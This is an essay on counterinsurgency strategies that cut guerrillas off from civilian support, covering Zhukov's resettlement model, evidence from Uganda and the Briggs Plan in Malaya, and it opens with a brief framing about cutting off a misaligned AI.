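# Counterinsurgency by separating insurgents from the population, and its lessons for cutting off a misaligned AI

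## Why do insurgents depend on civilians?

To separate insurgents from the population, a government moves civilians, fences them in, rations their food or closes a border, so that people who might feed, inform, hide or join the rebels can no longer reach them. The best-known case is the Briggs Plan, which the British began in Malaya in 1950 against communist guerrillas. Governments in Kenya, South Vietnam, Rhodesia and Mozambique later tried similar plans. This history also bears on how people might cut off a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject), because such a system would need chips, electricity and repairs that people now supply.

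An insurgency is an armed campaign against a government by a weaker side that avoids open battle and lives among or near civilians. Counterinsurgency is everything the government does to defeat it, whether military, political or administrative. Insurgents depend on civilians because they are the weaker side. *The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015), a review of statistical research on such wars, calls a conflict irregular when the government has a clear advantage in manpower, munitions, equipment or communications. It cites a count in which 54 percent of conflicts within states are irregular. Insurgents in these wars survive because they can strike and then disappear among civilians. Where the two sides are more evenly matched, an army gains little from learning where an enemy commander is, since he may be in a bunker far behind his own lines. An insurgent commander has no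 such lines to protect him, so a single villager who reveals his location can get him captured or killed.

### What guerrillas need

Mao Zedong's *On Guerrilla Warfare* (1937), a handbook from China's war against Japan, likens the people to water and the guerrillas to the fish that live in it. Mao was answering doubters who thought guerrillas could not last long behind enemy lines, but he warned that undisciplined troops make enemies of the people and then, like fish out of water, cannot survive. In Mao's terms, a government that separates insurgents from the population is trying to remove the water.

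Food is the plainest reason guerrillas need civilians nearby. The introduction to the U.S. Marine Corps edition of *Mao Tse-tung on Guerrilla Warfare* describes a guerrilla carrying three days' rice in a cloth tube around his neck. On the fourth day he has to find more, without a supply column that patrols would notice. Some bands loot. Others tax civilians for food, as did a rebel commander in Liberia who, according to Lidow's *Violent Order*, also punished soldiers who misbehaved. Taxes can bring in money as well, but people resent them. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, quotes a commander of the New People's Army, the communist guerrillas of the Philippines, who admitted that too much taxing had helped the government's army raise vigilante groups against his men.

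Recruits come from nearby because people tend to join alongside brothers, cousins and friends. In the Irish Republican Army (IRA) battalions whose rolls survive from 1916–23, brothers made up 37 to 58 percent of the men. Former contras, who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s, had on average five relatives in the contra army. Forced recruitment also requires being nearby, since insurgents have to reach people to make them join. By one estimate that Kalyvas cites, at least 80 percent of Soviet partisans after the spring of 1942 had joined unwillingly or because they had no alternative.

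Guerrillas also need somewhere to sleep and warning of patrols, but most of all they need their neighbours to keep quiet. A later IRA man said that "the community fed us, hid us, opened their homes to us". Few civilians have to do anything so active. Estimates of the share of a population that actively supports either side in a civil war cluster around 5 percent, with exceptions such as parts of El Salvador, where about a third of the peasants who had stayed supported the rebels. The guerrillas need everyone else only to refrain from informing on them. A government could therefore win over most of a district without stopping the few people who actually supply the guerrillas.

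People disagree about which of these needs matters most. Berman and Matanock build their basic model on information alone and leave out food, recruits and shelter, because they reason that a much stronger army can defeat the insurgents once somebody tells it where they are. The British in Malaya tried to cut off the insurgents' rice as well.

### The identification problem

Civilians' silence protects guerrillas only because guerrillas look like everybody else. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. Insurgents choose to be soldiers only some of the time. A Pakistani officer in Bangladesh complained that a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start work as an innocent farmer. The civilians around insurgents also refuse to point them out, or in some cases do not know who they are.

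Fighting insurgents takes governments enormous effort and money. The CIA estimated that fewer than one in a hundred of the nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that there were very few militants there. When the journalist asked why the government then kept half a million men in Kashmir, the officer answered that "you don't know who they are".

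Insurgents can identify their enemies more easily than the government can, since soldiers wear uniforms and officials work in known offices. But an informer looks like any other neighbour, and Kalyvas is clear that insurgents also have an acute identification problem. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. By 1983, the communist government of Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents inside insurgent units. Fear of such agents can do as much damage as the agents themselves. The New People's Army killed hundreds of its own members and supporters in a purge between 1986 and 1988. Neither side can fully identify its enemies, so both depend on what civilians choose to tell them.

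### Popular and tangible support

A villager may keep quiet about the guerrillas because he likes them or because he fears them, and they benefit either way. It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of civilian support. Popular support is civilians' sympathy for one side, whether or not they act on it. Tangible support is what insurgents actually receive: recruits, supplies, money, intelligence and safe places. A farmer who hates the guerrillas but leaves them rice because they shot the last man who refused gives tangible support without popular support. His cousin admires the guerrillas but can't send them anything because he lives behind a guarded fence.

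A case similar to the farmer's comes from Greece, where communist rebels kidnapped a BBC correspondent, Kenneth Matthews, in 1948, and he saw the districts they ran. After his release he told British officials that the rebels' administration was simple and effective, that people felt something like horror at their situation, and that he doubted more than 1 percent really supported the rebels. He also thought most would settle down under rebel rule if they believed it would last. This was one captive's impression, but the pattern is common. A Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war met some contras by chance in the forest and gave them food. After that he could not go back to being neutral, and two years later, under pressure from both sides, he was a contra fighter.

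Civilians' behaviour is poor evidence of their sympathies. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, the same rice farmer might sit through an anti-government rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local communist insurgents, the Vietcong, would report that 90 percent of villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted. Both could be telling the truth about what people did. Better evidence of attitudes is sometimes surprising. In wartime France, the Vichy authorities opened private letters. Of 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region in December 1943 that mentioned acts the regime listed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the Resistance and 142 were sympathetic.

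The two kinds of support usually go together across whole countries. Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill of RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, compared 30 insurgencies in *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010) and found five exceptions. In Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan, most people in the area of conflict wanted the government to win, but the rebels kept their supplies, mainly from backers abroad, and the government lost. In Turkey and Croatia, the government lacked majority support in the area but cut the rebels' supplies and won.

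### Rebellion as a system of inputs

*Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (Wolf, 1965) argues that a rebellion can do without popular sympathy if it can use money and threats to get enough food, recruits, weapons and intelligence. Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, wrote it just as the United States was sending ground troops to Vietnam. He was challenging the American thinking of the early 1960s, which put sympathy first and aimed to win "hearts and minds" with security, better government and economic development.

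Wolf and his colleague Nathan Leites developed the idea over the next five years. *Rebellion and Authority* (Leites and Wolf, 1970) treats a rebellion as a system that turns inputs into attacks and other rebel activity, much as a firm turns materials into goods. Recruits, information, shelter and food almost always come from inside the country, while trained organisers, publicity, equipment and initial funding often come from outside. Leites and Wolf add that the population supplying the internal inputs can be quite small.

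A government can attack such a system at several points. It can make the inputs harder to get, disrupt the organisation that turns them into fighting units, destroy those units, and protect their targets. Separating insurgents from the population does the first. Advocates of winning hearts and minds try to reduce demand, meaning people's appetite for rebellion, whereas Leites and Wolf wanted to start with supply. Arsenault (2020) points out in *Revisiting an Alternative Approach to Fighting Small Wars* that they did not object to winning people over. But they thought it was slow, and feared that a government might lose the war while waiting for it to work.

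On the supply view, development aid can help the guerrillas. If the government helps a village grow more rice and asks for nothing in return, the guerrillas have more rice to take, or to buy at a lower price. Wolf therefore wanted aid to be conditional on villagers helping to keep food from the guerrillas. The approach assumes that people mostly respond to gain and to fear of harm, whatever their loyalties.

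Others at RAND criticised that assumption, as Austin Long recounts in *On "Other War"* (2006), his history of RAND's work on the subject. Albert Wohlstetter observed that the logic, taken to its limit, would recommend making the population so poor that it had nothing left to give the rebels, which would be bad in itself and might turn outside opinion against the government. Daniel Ellsberg's objection was more fundamental because it used the theory's own terms. Suppose that villagers' help costs either side the same amount, *x*. If the government's measures make people angry, the rebels may still get that help for *x* while the government has to pay more. Harsh measures that raise the rebels' costs today can therefore shift prices overall in the rebels' favour. Leites and Wolf argue persuasively that inputs matter more directly than opinions do, but Ellsberg's point still holds because opinions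 affect what the inputs cost. It applies especially to any policy that drives people from their homes.

### Three ways to stop civilians helping

Governments have broadly three responses to civilians who supply insurgents. One is to try to win those civilians over through services, fair administration and protection. Berman and Matanock (2015), in *What Do We Know, and Need to Know, About Successful Counterinsurgency?*, report some success with this in Iraq, where each dollar per head that American commanders spent on local projects was associated with 1.6 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 residents over half a year. But they conclude that most development programmes fail to reduce violence locally, and that such projects work when they are small, depend on the community's co-operation and have troops stationed in the same district.

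Governments can also punish people who help insurgents, but a government that cannot tell who supplied the food is likely to punish the whole village. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argues that violence that targets people for the group they belong to, regardless of what they did, is often counterproductive. One reason is that joining the guerrillas may keep a family safe when staying neutral no longer does.

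The third response is to make help physically impossible. Separation, in this sense, is any measure that physically stops civilians and insurgents from exchanging people, goods or information. It takes several forms, which governments often combine:

- Resettlement: the government forcibly moves civilians from places insurgents can reach to places it controls. In Malaya the new fenced settlements bore the name New Villages from 1952.
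- Regroupment: it concentrates estate and mine workers in guarded housing near their existing work, so that they keep their jobs but live behind a fence.
- Food denial: it rations food, searches people on their way out to the fields, and limits how much anyone may store or transport.
- Fences and closed borders: it puts a barrier between insurgents and their suppliers, around a single village or along a frontier. The French closed Algeria's borders with Tunisia and Morocco in this way, with the Morice Line.
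- Deportation: it sends suspected helpers, sometimes with their families, out of the country.

Unlike the other measures, such as moving villagers, closing borders cuts insurgents off from weapons, money and sanctuary. A sanctuary is a place, usually across a border, where they can rest and resupply beyond the government's reach.

The third response appeals to officials because they don't need to know what anyone thinks, or even who the helpers are. A reader who commented on Arsenault's article recalled being taught at a State Department training centre in 1970, before he went to Vietnam as an adviser, that the lesson of Malaya was to move people so that peasants could not supply rice even if they wanted to. This also makes the method harsh, because a fence or removal order affects the man who fed the guerrillas, the neighbour who hated them and the children of both. A family that has just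 lost its house and fields may find it hard to tell separation from punishment.

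## When should moving civilians weaken a rebellion, in theory?

A government that shoots villagers for feeding guerrillas is trying to frighten other villagers out of doing the same. If it removes the whole village, it doesn't need to frighten anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling called the first approach coercion, which leaves people a choice but makes one option painful, and the second brute force, which leaves them no choice. Coercion has to be public because people can't obey a demand they haven't heard, while brute force works better in secret. *Population Resettlement in War* (Zhukov 2013) describes how the Soviet police, when deporting families from western Ukraine in the 1940s, generally arrived in the middle of the night and told local party activists only hours beforehand.

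Kalyvas's theory of coercive violence in civil wars implies that governments should seldom deport people en masse unless they do not mean to rule them afterwards or the rebels are very weak. Yet the Soviet Union moved people out of western Ukraine, even though it meant to keep the region and faced a strong rebellion there. Zhukov built a mathematical model to explain why a government in that position would move people, and under what conditions doing so should work.

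### A contest for supporters

The model divides people in a conflict zone into the government's side, the rebels' side and neutral civilians. Each side punishes people it believes support the other. Each side's violence has a rate and a selectivity, the share that hits real opponents rather than bystanders. Zhukov assumes that rebels are more selective because they can identify their enemies more easily. Civilians want safety above all, and they join a side faster when its supporters are safer.

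Suppose both sides punish at a rate of 1, with a selectivity of 0.3 for the government and 0.7 for the rebels. Rebel supporters then suffer 0.3 from the government's violence, and government supporters suffer 0.7 from the rebels' violence. Neutral civilians suffer the violence that misses its intended targets, which is 0.7 from the government and 0.3 from the rebels, or 1.0 in all. Staying neutral is therefore the most dangerous option, and helping the rebels is the safest.

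In symbols, let pG and pR be the two sides' rates of punishment, and sG and sR their selectivities. The selective violence that hits the rebels is hG = pG × sG, and the selective violence that hits the government's side is hR = pR × sR. Neutral civilians join the two sides at these rates:

- government: 1 − hR / (pG + pR)
- rebels: 1 − hG / (pG + pR)

In the example, the rates are 0.65 for the government and 0.85 for the rebels. Each side loses people to its opponent's selective violence, and a further share u to disease and other natural causes. New civilians keep arriving, and the contest runs until one side has died out. The side with the higher ratio of joining to losses survives.

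As long as both sides live entirely off local people, that ratio favours whichever side inflicts more selective violence. A less selective government can compensate by punishing more. With the numbers above, it would have to raise its punishment from 1 to 2.33 to draw level, which would inflict 1.63 on bystanders, more than five times as much as the rebels do. The rebels can respond by raising their own rate, which forces the government to escalate again. A shortage of ammunition or rules on the use of force may stop it before it gets ahead. Until it gets ahead, its violence drives frightened civilians mostly to the rebels.

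### How removal changes the contest

Moving civilians out of the area reduces the number who can join either side. By itself this gets the government nowhere, because local support shrinks in the same proportion for both sides and the rebels keep their lead. Removal helps only if the government relies on local support less than the rebels do. Zhukov therefore gives each side outside resources, such as reserves, conscripts and revenue, that do not depend on local goodwill. If d is the share of civilians who have gone, and aG and aR are the two sides' outside resources, the joining rates become:

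- government: (1 − d) × (1 − hR / (pG + pR)) + aG
- rebels: (1 − d) × (1 − hG / (pG + pR)) + aR

As d rises, local support counts for less and outside resources count for more. The government now has two routes to victory. It can inflict more selective violence than the rebels, as before, or it can resettle so many people that the rebels' local advantage no longer decides the contest. The paper's appendix gives the threshold. When the rebels lead in selective violence, the government wins if the share of civilians it resettles is greater than

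1 − f − (pG + pR) × [aG × (hG + u) − aR × (hR + u)] / [(pG + pR + u) × (hR − hG)]

where f is the share who flee of their own accord.

To continue the example, let natural losses be 0.1, let nobody flee, and let outside resources be 0.3 for the government and 0.05 for the rebels. The square bracket in the top line is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.08, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.16. The bottom line is 2.1 × 0.4, or 0.84. Dividing 0.16 by 0.84 gives 0.19, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.81, so the government has to move about 81 percent of the civilians. The table shows how that share changes with the other numbers.

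| Government's outside resources | Rebels' outside resources | Government's selectivity | Share the government must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | about 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | about 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | nothing short of 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 33% |

Once every civilian has been moved, both sides live on outside resources alone. The government then needs more than twice the rebels' outside resources to win, because it loses people twice as fast, at a rate of 0.8 against 0.4. If the rebels' outside resources rise to 0.15, the government has only twice as much and cannot win. A rebel army well supplied by a neighbouring country could therefore survive in an empty countryside. The paper's main text says only that resettlement must be "sufficiently high", and the upper limit on the rebels' outside resources appears in the appendix.

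Resettlement is also unnecessary for a very strong government. In the example, a government whose outside resources exceed about 1.15 wins without moving anyone, while below 0.1 no amount of resettlement is enough. The policy makes sense only between these levels, when the government can keep an army in the field without local help but can't simply overwhelm the rebels. Better intelligence reduces the need for resettlement. Raising the government's selectivity from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the share of civilians it must move by as much as raising its outside resources from 0.3 to 0.8.

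These percentages are only illustrations, and an official could not use the formula to work out how many villages to move. Zhukov tested the model on Soviet records from Ukraine, which broadly support it, but he had to estimate the government's capacity from such things as the distance to the nearest railway.

### Relocation as a way of sorting people

In Zhukov's model, the people who move drop out of the war. Adam Lichtenheld (2020), in *Explaining Population Displacement Strategies in Civil Wars*, argues that moving them also gives the government information, through what he calls "guilt by location." An army that can't tell guerrillas from farmers can order everyone into a camp, then treat anyone who stays behind as a rebel or a rebel's helper.

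This kind of sorting works only if people have some choice. If soldiers put every family on a train, where people end up reveals nothing about their loyalties. An order to move or be shot is coercion in Schelling's sense, and it is informative only because some people, often a great many, disobey it. During Kenya's Shifta war in the 1960s, nearly half of the people the government meant to relocate stayed outside its villages.

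An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 500 of 10,000 villagers help the rebels. The army orders everyone into a camp, and 90 percent of the ordinary villagers obey, but only 20 percent of the helpers do. That puts 100 helpers in the camp and leaves 400 outside with 950 ordinary villagers. The share of helpers among the people the army might shoot rises from 5 to 30 percent, which is a large gain in selectivity, although seven in ten of those people have still done nothing for the rebels. If half of the ordinary villagers refuse to move, the same 400 helpers make up only 8 percent of those outside, and the army has learned very little about who helps the rebels.

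Sorting, when it works, would also help a government in Zhukov's model, because a more selective government needs to move fewer people. The two accounts are compatible, since a single camp could both cut off the rebels' food and help the government identify their helpers. They differ over why governments choose relocation, and the evidence on that is harder to interpret.

### The evidence from many wars

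Lichtenheld, in *Supplemental Materials for “Population Displacement Strategies in Civil War”*, explains how a team of four classified 160 civil wars fought between 1945 and 2008. They looked for cases in which a government or rebel group had deliberately displaced civilians, using as a rough guide at least 1,000 people for at least a month. They separated three practices:

- Cleansing permanently expels a particular ethnic, religious or political group.
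- Depopulation empties an area of everyone, usually by bombing or shelling it.
- Forced relocation concentrates people inside the conflict zone or close to it.

In the supplement's comparison of war outcomes, governments used relocation in 52 of the wars, cleansing in 30 and depopulation in 11. The dataset is more complete than Zhukov's earlier list of 90 campaigns, which Lichtenheld found was missing 40 cases since 1945.

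Relocation was much more common in irregular wars than in others. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of relocation rather than no displacement were seven to nine times as high in irregular wars, though the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error in one model from about 2 to 30. Cleansing, by contrast, tended to be less common in irregular wars. It was more common where the rebels claimed to fight for an ethnic group, because soldiers could use ethnicity to decide whom to suspect without moving people into camps. Relocation was also more likely in border regions and when the government was fighting another war at the same time. The rebels' military strength made no clear difference to the likelihood of relocation.

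All this fits the sorting theory, which predicts relocation where a government is short of both information and troops. It fits nearly as well with the theory that governments relocate people to deny rebels food and recruits, because guerrillas hiding in remote villages are likely to eat there too. Lichtenheld tried two measures meant to capture denial, and neither predicted relocation. But one of them was a link to the drug trade, which reveals little about whether rebels depend on villagers for food. A later version of the analysis, Lichtenheld's *Cross-National Evidence, 1945–2017* (2024), describes the statistics as an indirect test, which seems right because they show where governments relocate people but not why.

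Governments relocated civilians more often when the rebels had support from outside the country, which is where Zhukov's formula gives relocation less chance of working. Such support raises the share of civilians the government must move, sometimes beyond what is possible. Governments that relocated civilians won 21 of their 52 wars, drew 18 and lost 13, while those that displaced nobody won 38 of 67. The difference in outcomes between the types of displacement was not statistically significant, and since governments seem to turn to relocation in difficult wars, we can't tell from these figures whether the policy helped or hurt them.

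### Uganda

The best evidence for sorting comes from Uganda, where the government fought a series of rebellions between 1986 and 2006. The largest camps were in the north, where the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) was raiding villages and ambushing army posts. At first people hid in the bush or went to a nearby town for a few days, then came home. Later the government ordered them into camps. One man who moved to a camp recalled that many people ignored the order until the army announced that it would assume anyone still in the villages was a collaborator and shoot them. A few days later it began bombing villages. By 2005, according to the UN refugee agency, about 1.8 million people were living in some 250 camps across the north, though some had fled there from the rebels without waiting for an order.

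Lichtenheld (2024), in *Forced Relocation in Uganda*, compares rebellions in which the same government did and did not relocate civilians. The character of the country and its rulers did not change from one rebellion to the next, so it cannot explain the difference. He spent six months in Uganda in 2016 and 2017. His supplement records 230 interviews, including with senior officials, commanders, ordinary soldiers and militiamen, and 85 group discussions in 42 sub-counties. He did not tell officials and soldiers that he was studying displacement. He usually asked about strategy and tactics and waited for them to bring up the camps.

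Some soldiers described almost exactly what the theory predicts. They said that before the camps they couldn't tell rebels from civilians, but that afterwards the good people were inside and they could treat anyone they found outside as a rebel or collaborator. They also valued the camps as a source of recruits. People there had no work and nothing to sell, so the army could press them to join the fight. Zhukov's model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a person who moves is lost to both sides.

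Men who helped uproot whole districts have reason to remember, years later, that they had a sound military purpose. Lichtenheld recognises this risk and checked their accounts against parliamentary minutes, local security reports and newspapers from the time. The interviews are good evidence that soldiers used the camps to decide whom to attack. They don't establish whether the people attacked were rebels, and a soldier who presumes that everyone outside the camps is guilty has no way of finding out that he was wrong. In the wars Lichtenheld studied closely, governments moved civilians both to sort the population and to keep civilians from supporting the rebels.

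### Assumptions that may not hold

Both accounts simplify what civilians want. Some people join rebels for land, loot or a cause, and Zhukov (2013), in *Population Resettlement in War Online Appendix*, extends the model to let each side offer such rewards. A lead in selective violence is then neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. If the rebels offer a reward worth 0.2 on the model's scale and the government offers nothing, the share of civilians the government must move in the first example rises from 81 to 86 percent. Zhukov concludes that a government can always win if it resettles enough people, even if it is behind in both violence and rewards. But his formula for this case omits the rebels' outside resources. When these are included, a well-supplied rebellion can again survive the removal of every civilian.

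Anger at resettlement would act like a reward for joining the rebels, which is close to Daniel Ellsberg's objection to Leites and Wolf. In this model, though, only the anger of people who have not yet moved matters, because the guards stop everyone else from acting on theirs.

Whether moving civilians works therefore depends heavily on the guards. Suppose one in five of the people moved can still help either side as before. In the example that called for moving 81 percent of civilians, the government would now fail even if it moved all of them, because only 80 percent would be out of reach. The Soviet government largely avoided this problem by sending families to Siberia, the Far East and Central Asia. Lichtenheld classes that campaign as cleansing, and the British one in Malaya as relocation. Zhukov's evidence comes from removals that put people thousands of kilometres from the rebels, so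 it may overstate how well it works to move them to a fenced village near their old fields.

Guards have to keep villagers in the camps and rebels out, and in Uganda they sometimes could not stop the LRA from entering. Researchers at Tufts University documented victims' experiences of LRA attacks on three of the northern camps. These attacks became central to the International Criminal Court's case against Dominic Ongwen, a former LRA commander. Rebels who can enter a camp find many families in one place and can rob them or kidnap recruits. They can also punish people for obeying the government, which makes moving less safe and gives civilians less reason to comply.

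Selectivity may not stay fixed either. A side that is gaining supporters gets more information from them, so it should make fewer mistakes. Zhukov simulated this in wars without resettlement and found that they ended the same way but took longer, as the side losing informants used violence more and more indiscriminately. But both sides in those simulations began with a selectivity of 0.5, so they do not cover a government that starts out knowing much less than the rebels, which is the kind most likely to resettle people.

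Finally, moving people costs the government nothing in the model. Real camps need guards, food, water and land, which come out of the same outside resources that give the government its advantage in the model. Suppose the cost rises in proportion to the number of people moved, and keeping the entire population in camps would use up two-thirds of those resources. No amount of resettlement would then be enough in the 81 percent example. The government could spend less on each camp, but people would go hungry, as they did in Uganda, and would have more reason to slip out.

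## How did the Briggs Plan work?

The Malayan Emergency was a war between the British-run government of Malaya and the Malayan Communist Party (MCP). It began in June 1948, after guerrillas murdered three European planters in the state of Perak, and officially ended in July 1960, three years after Malaya became independent. The British called it an emergency because they kept the ordinary civil law and added special regulations. These eventually allowed detention without trial and deportation, and restricted where people could live and how much rice they could carry.

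During the Second World War the MCP had led the main resistance to the Japanese, and Allied aircraft had dropped supplies to its fighters. Many of them returned to the jungle in 1948 with weapons they had hidden, and formed the party's guerrilla army, the Malayan National Liberation Army (MNLA). In the RAND report *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, Komer (1972), who had run the American pacification programme in Vietnam, put the army's strength at about 12,000 in 1948 and a little over 7,000 in 1951. In the US Army War College paper *Counterinsurgency Operations in Malaya, 1948-1960*, Hickey (1971) wrote that it never exceeded 8,000.

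The guerrillas attacked police posts, ambushed vehicles, slashed rubber trees and killed people who worked with the government. Incidents averaged 450 to 500 a month from July 1950 to the end of 1951, and fell to about 100 a month by early 1953. Historians disagree about how much of that fall to credit to resettlement. Over the whole war, 6,710 MNLA members were killed, 1,287 were captured and 2,702 surrendered.

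### Who fed the guerrillas

The MNLA had almost no help from abroad, which in Zhukov's terms made it the kind of rebellion that should suffer most when civilians are moved out of its reach. It also couldn't feed itself. About 80 percent of Malaya was thick jungle, where wild food made a poor diet and aircraft could spot any large garden. The aboriginal people of the deep jungle grew little more than they ate.

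The guerrillas therefore got their food from outside the jungle, through the Min Yuen ("people's movement"), the MCP's network of civilian suppliers and informants. Its members worked in small cells and collected rice, medicine, money, news and recruits, often by threats. According to Komer, the British estimated in 1952 that it had about 11,000 active workers, of whom 3,500 to 4,000 carried arms. Hickey gives 35,000, counting both willing and unwilling agents. The estimates probably differ because it was hard to decide whether people who gave supplies under threat belonged to the network.

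Most of these suppliers were Chinese "squatters". About half a million people had moved to the edge of the jungle during and after the Japanese occupation to escape persecution, unemployment and hunger, and they grew food there on land they had no title to. The government had little presence among them. Many of their settlements had no police post, few officials spoke Chinese, and only 228 of Malaya's 10,000 policemen in 1948 were Chinese. The MCP had established itself in these areas instead, and about 70 percent of the guerrillas reportedly came from the squatters and labourers of the jungle fringe.

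The MNLA got little support from outside the Chinese community, which made up about 38 percent of the population. A British patrol therefore knew which community to suspect, but not which members of it. Most Chinese probably took neither side, and some backed the MCP's Nationalist rivals.

In 1948, frightened security force patrols with almost no information burned huts and shot people who ran away. That December, a patrol of Scots Guards killed 24 unarmed villagers near Batang Kali, in Selangor. In 1949 the government controlled the shooting better and turned to mass detention. Under Regulation 17D, troops and police rounded up the whole population of 16 rural areas.

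The government also deported more than 30,000 people over the whole Emergency, most of them before the end of 1952. They included 29,287 Chinese, or more than one in every hundred Chinese in Malaya. The government could deport so many because most rural Chinese were not citizens. Deportation put suspected helpers out of the guerrillas' reach, but it depended on another country's willingness to take them. When the communists won the civil war in China in 1949, British officials feared that the new government would train deportees and send them back. They suspended deportations from late that year until 1951 and returned to a scheme to resettle the squatters inside Malaya, which the High Commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney, had been developing since December 1948.

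### Briggs's design

Resettlement moved slowly at first because land belonged to the Malay states, whose governments did not want to spend money on Chinese squatters or give up land reserved for Malays. Meanwhile the guerrillas grew bolder, and in February 1950 they overran the police post at Bukit Kepong in Johore. The British government brought Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs out of retirement for the new post of Director of Operations. He arrived in April, toured the country, and on 24 May submitted what became known as the Briggs Plan. *Malaya*, a collection of British official papers (Stockwell, 1995), gives the plan's formal purpose as "the elimination of the communist organisation and armed forces in Malaya".

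Briggs first set up a war executive committee in each state and district, where civil officials, police and soldiers had to run the campaign together. Each district committee planned how to resettle the squatters in its area, and the state committee approved the plan. The committees later ran food controls as well. The army usually assigned a brigade to each state and a battalion to each district, so that a commander stayed in one place long enough to know it.

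Briggs could direct military and police operations but had no executive authority over the civil service. He wanted political and administrative reforms as well as fences, but senior civil servants resisted the reforms because Malay leaders strongly opposed spending on the squatters or giving them political rights. While he was in Malaya, the plan therefore consisted mostly of controls.

Resettlement started in Johore, in the far south, on 1 June 1950 and in neighbouring Negri Sembilan on 1 August. Briggs planned to work steadily north through the peninsula, "rolling up" the MCP as he went.

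*The Briggs Plan* (Hack, 2021) describes an attempt to control space and goods as well as people. Besides interrupting supplies, Briggs wanted to give villagers an excuse to refuse the guerrillas, since a villager behind a fence could say that the guards searched everyone. He also wanted to make guerrillas who still needed food approach the settlements by more predictable routes, where soldiers could wait for them.

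The ambushes let the army find guerrillas, which it had failed to do for two years. When battalions swept the jungle in 1948 and 1949, most guerrillas heard them coming and left. In October 1951 Briggs directed troops to give up large operations for small ones based on intelligence. Platoons typically spent twenty days in the jungle and ten out of it. British researchers later found that soldiers there did best when they fired from no more than 20 yards, which meant lying in wait where they expected someone to walk. A man near a village fence at night, during curfew and with a bag of rice, was also much more likely to be a guerrilla or a supplier than a man running away from a patrol in daylight. The fence therefore helped the government tell guerrillas and suppliers from other people, as well as reducing the guerrillas' food.

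The northward advance went less well. Troops would clear an area and move on, but according to Hack, the operations were too short and covered too little of each communist district to stop the MCP from rebuilding its organisation.

### Moving half a million people

Troops and police usually surrounded a squatter settlement before dawn. They gave no warning because officials expected people would otherwise disappear into the jungle. Each family loaded its belongings and animals onto a lorry. In *Civilians in the Crossfire*, Tan describes people in shock who protested that they had never helped the communists. Some stalled by saying they were ill or had to round up livestock. Most gave in when officials told them families would get plots in the new settlement in order of arrival.

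The terms were fairly generous on paper. Briggs planned communities of about 1,000 people, with piped water, electric light, a school, a dispensary and a market. Each household would get a sixth of an acre for its house and garden, and title to the land it farmed. Officials paid people on the spot for crops and anything else they had to leave behind. A family that moved more than two miles also got an allowance for five months while it grew new crops. To run the settlements, the government recruited about 430 resettlement officers, many of them young educated Chinese. Some came from the forestry, game, mines and survey departments, which had little to do because the countryside was too dangerous to work in.

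Komer, who was looking for lessons the American military could use, credits careful planning for the programme's success, though he admits that soldiers moved some early groups before there was anywhere to put them. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (2025), a review of the historical research that draws on local files and interviews with villagers, describes much worse conditions. Officials were short of building materials and earth-moving equipment. Some were afraid to visit the sites they were choosing, and they picked ones that flooded. Settlers shared a few standpipes, and many farmers had too little land to support themselves. By late 1951 several settlements were close to shutting down, but the government could not afford to move them again.

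Security in the settlements was often poor. Some had one strand of barbed wire and no lights along the fence, and the home guards, villagers who were supposed to defend them, sometimes had only batons. Anthony Short, who worked in the 1960s as official historian of the Emergency, judged that the authorities completed very little resettlement in 1951. Without wire and lights, he thought, moving families out of their homes only made guerrillas walk further for their supplies.

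Much of this was due to the speed of resettlement. By Komer's count, 117,000 people were living in 82 finished or nearly finished settlements at the end of 1950, and 395,000 in 429 settlements a year later, an increase of more than 5,000 people a week. The government could pay for this because the Korean War raised rubber and tin prices and nearly doubled its revenue.

Counts differ, partly because surveyors could not safely visit many squatters and so never knew how many there were. Specialists tend to put the most trust in figures from Kernial Singh Sandhu, a geographer who did fieldwork in the villages in 1961–62. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* lists them alongside official figures.

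| Count | Moved by the end of 1951 | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhu | 385,000 | 573,000 in 480 villages |
| Government paper, April 1953 | 401,698 in 343 areas | about 502,000 expected |
| Komer | 395,000 in 429 villages | about 530,000 in 557 villages |

An intelligence review from 1952 put the number of people resettled by September 1951 at 450,000, which looks too high compared with the other figures. The number of villages depends on what counts as a village. About half of those in Komer's list were extensions of existing towns and villages, and his total also includes 139 villages for Malays. Still, all three counts in the table imply that between two-thirds and four-fifths of those who were resettled had moved by the end of 1951. The settlements, or New Villages, eventually held about a tenth of Malaya's population.

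Regroupment began in 1951 and affected even more people, about 650,000 workers on rubber estates and tin mines. Where their houses already stood close together, the government put a fence and guards around them. Other workers had to move, sometimes into the same settlements as the squatters. Employers shared the cost. Published figures vary widely, partly because some totals combine the two programmes. *The Emergency Regulations of Malaya Causes and Effect* (1965) counts nearly 650,000 people "resettled or regrouped" in more than 550 villages, while Hack puts the number who moved under the plan at over a million.

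In August 1950 the MCP ordered a campaign against resettlement, and guerrillas killed people who co-operated. Hickey records that they murdered 334 civilians in 1949, 646 in 1950 and 532 in 1951.

### A day in a New Village

Curfew ended at six in the morning. By then rubber tappers were queuing at the gate, where guards searched everybody who left. In the strictest periods a worker could take out only a bottle of water, not tea or coffee, which the guerrillas would have enjoyed. Nobody could carry lunch, so people worked through midday without eating. Plantation workers had to be back by three in the afternoon, and the gate closed for the night at five. Soldiers assumed they could shoot anyone moving outside after curfew.

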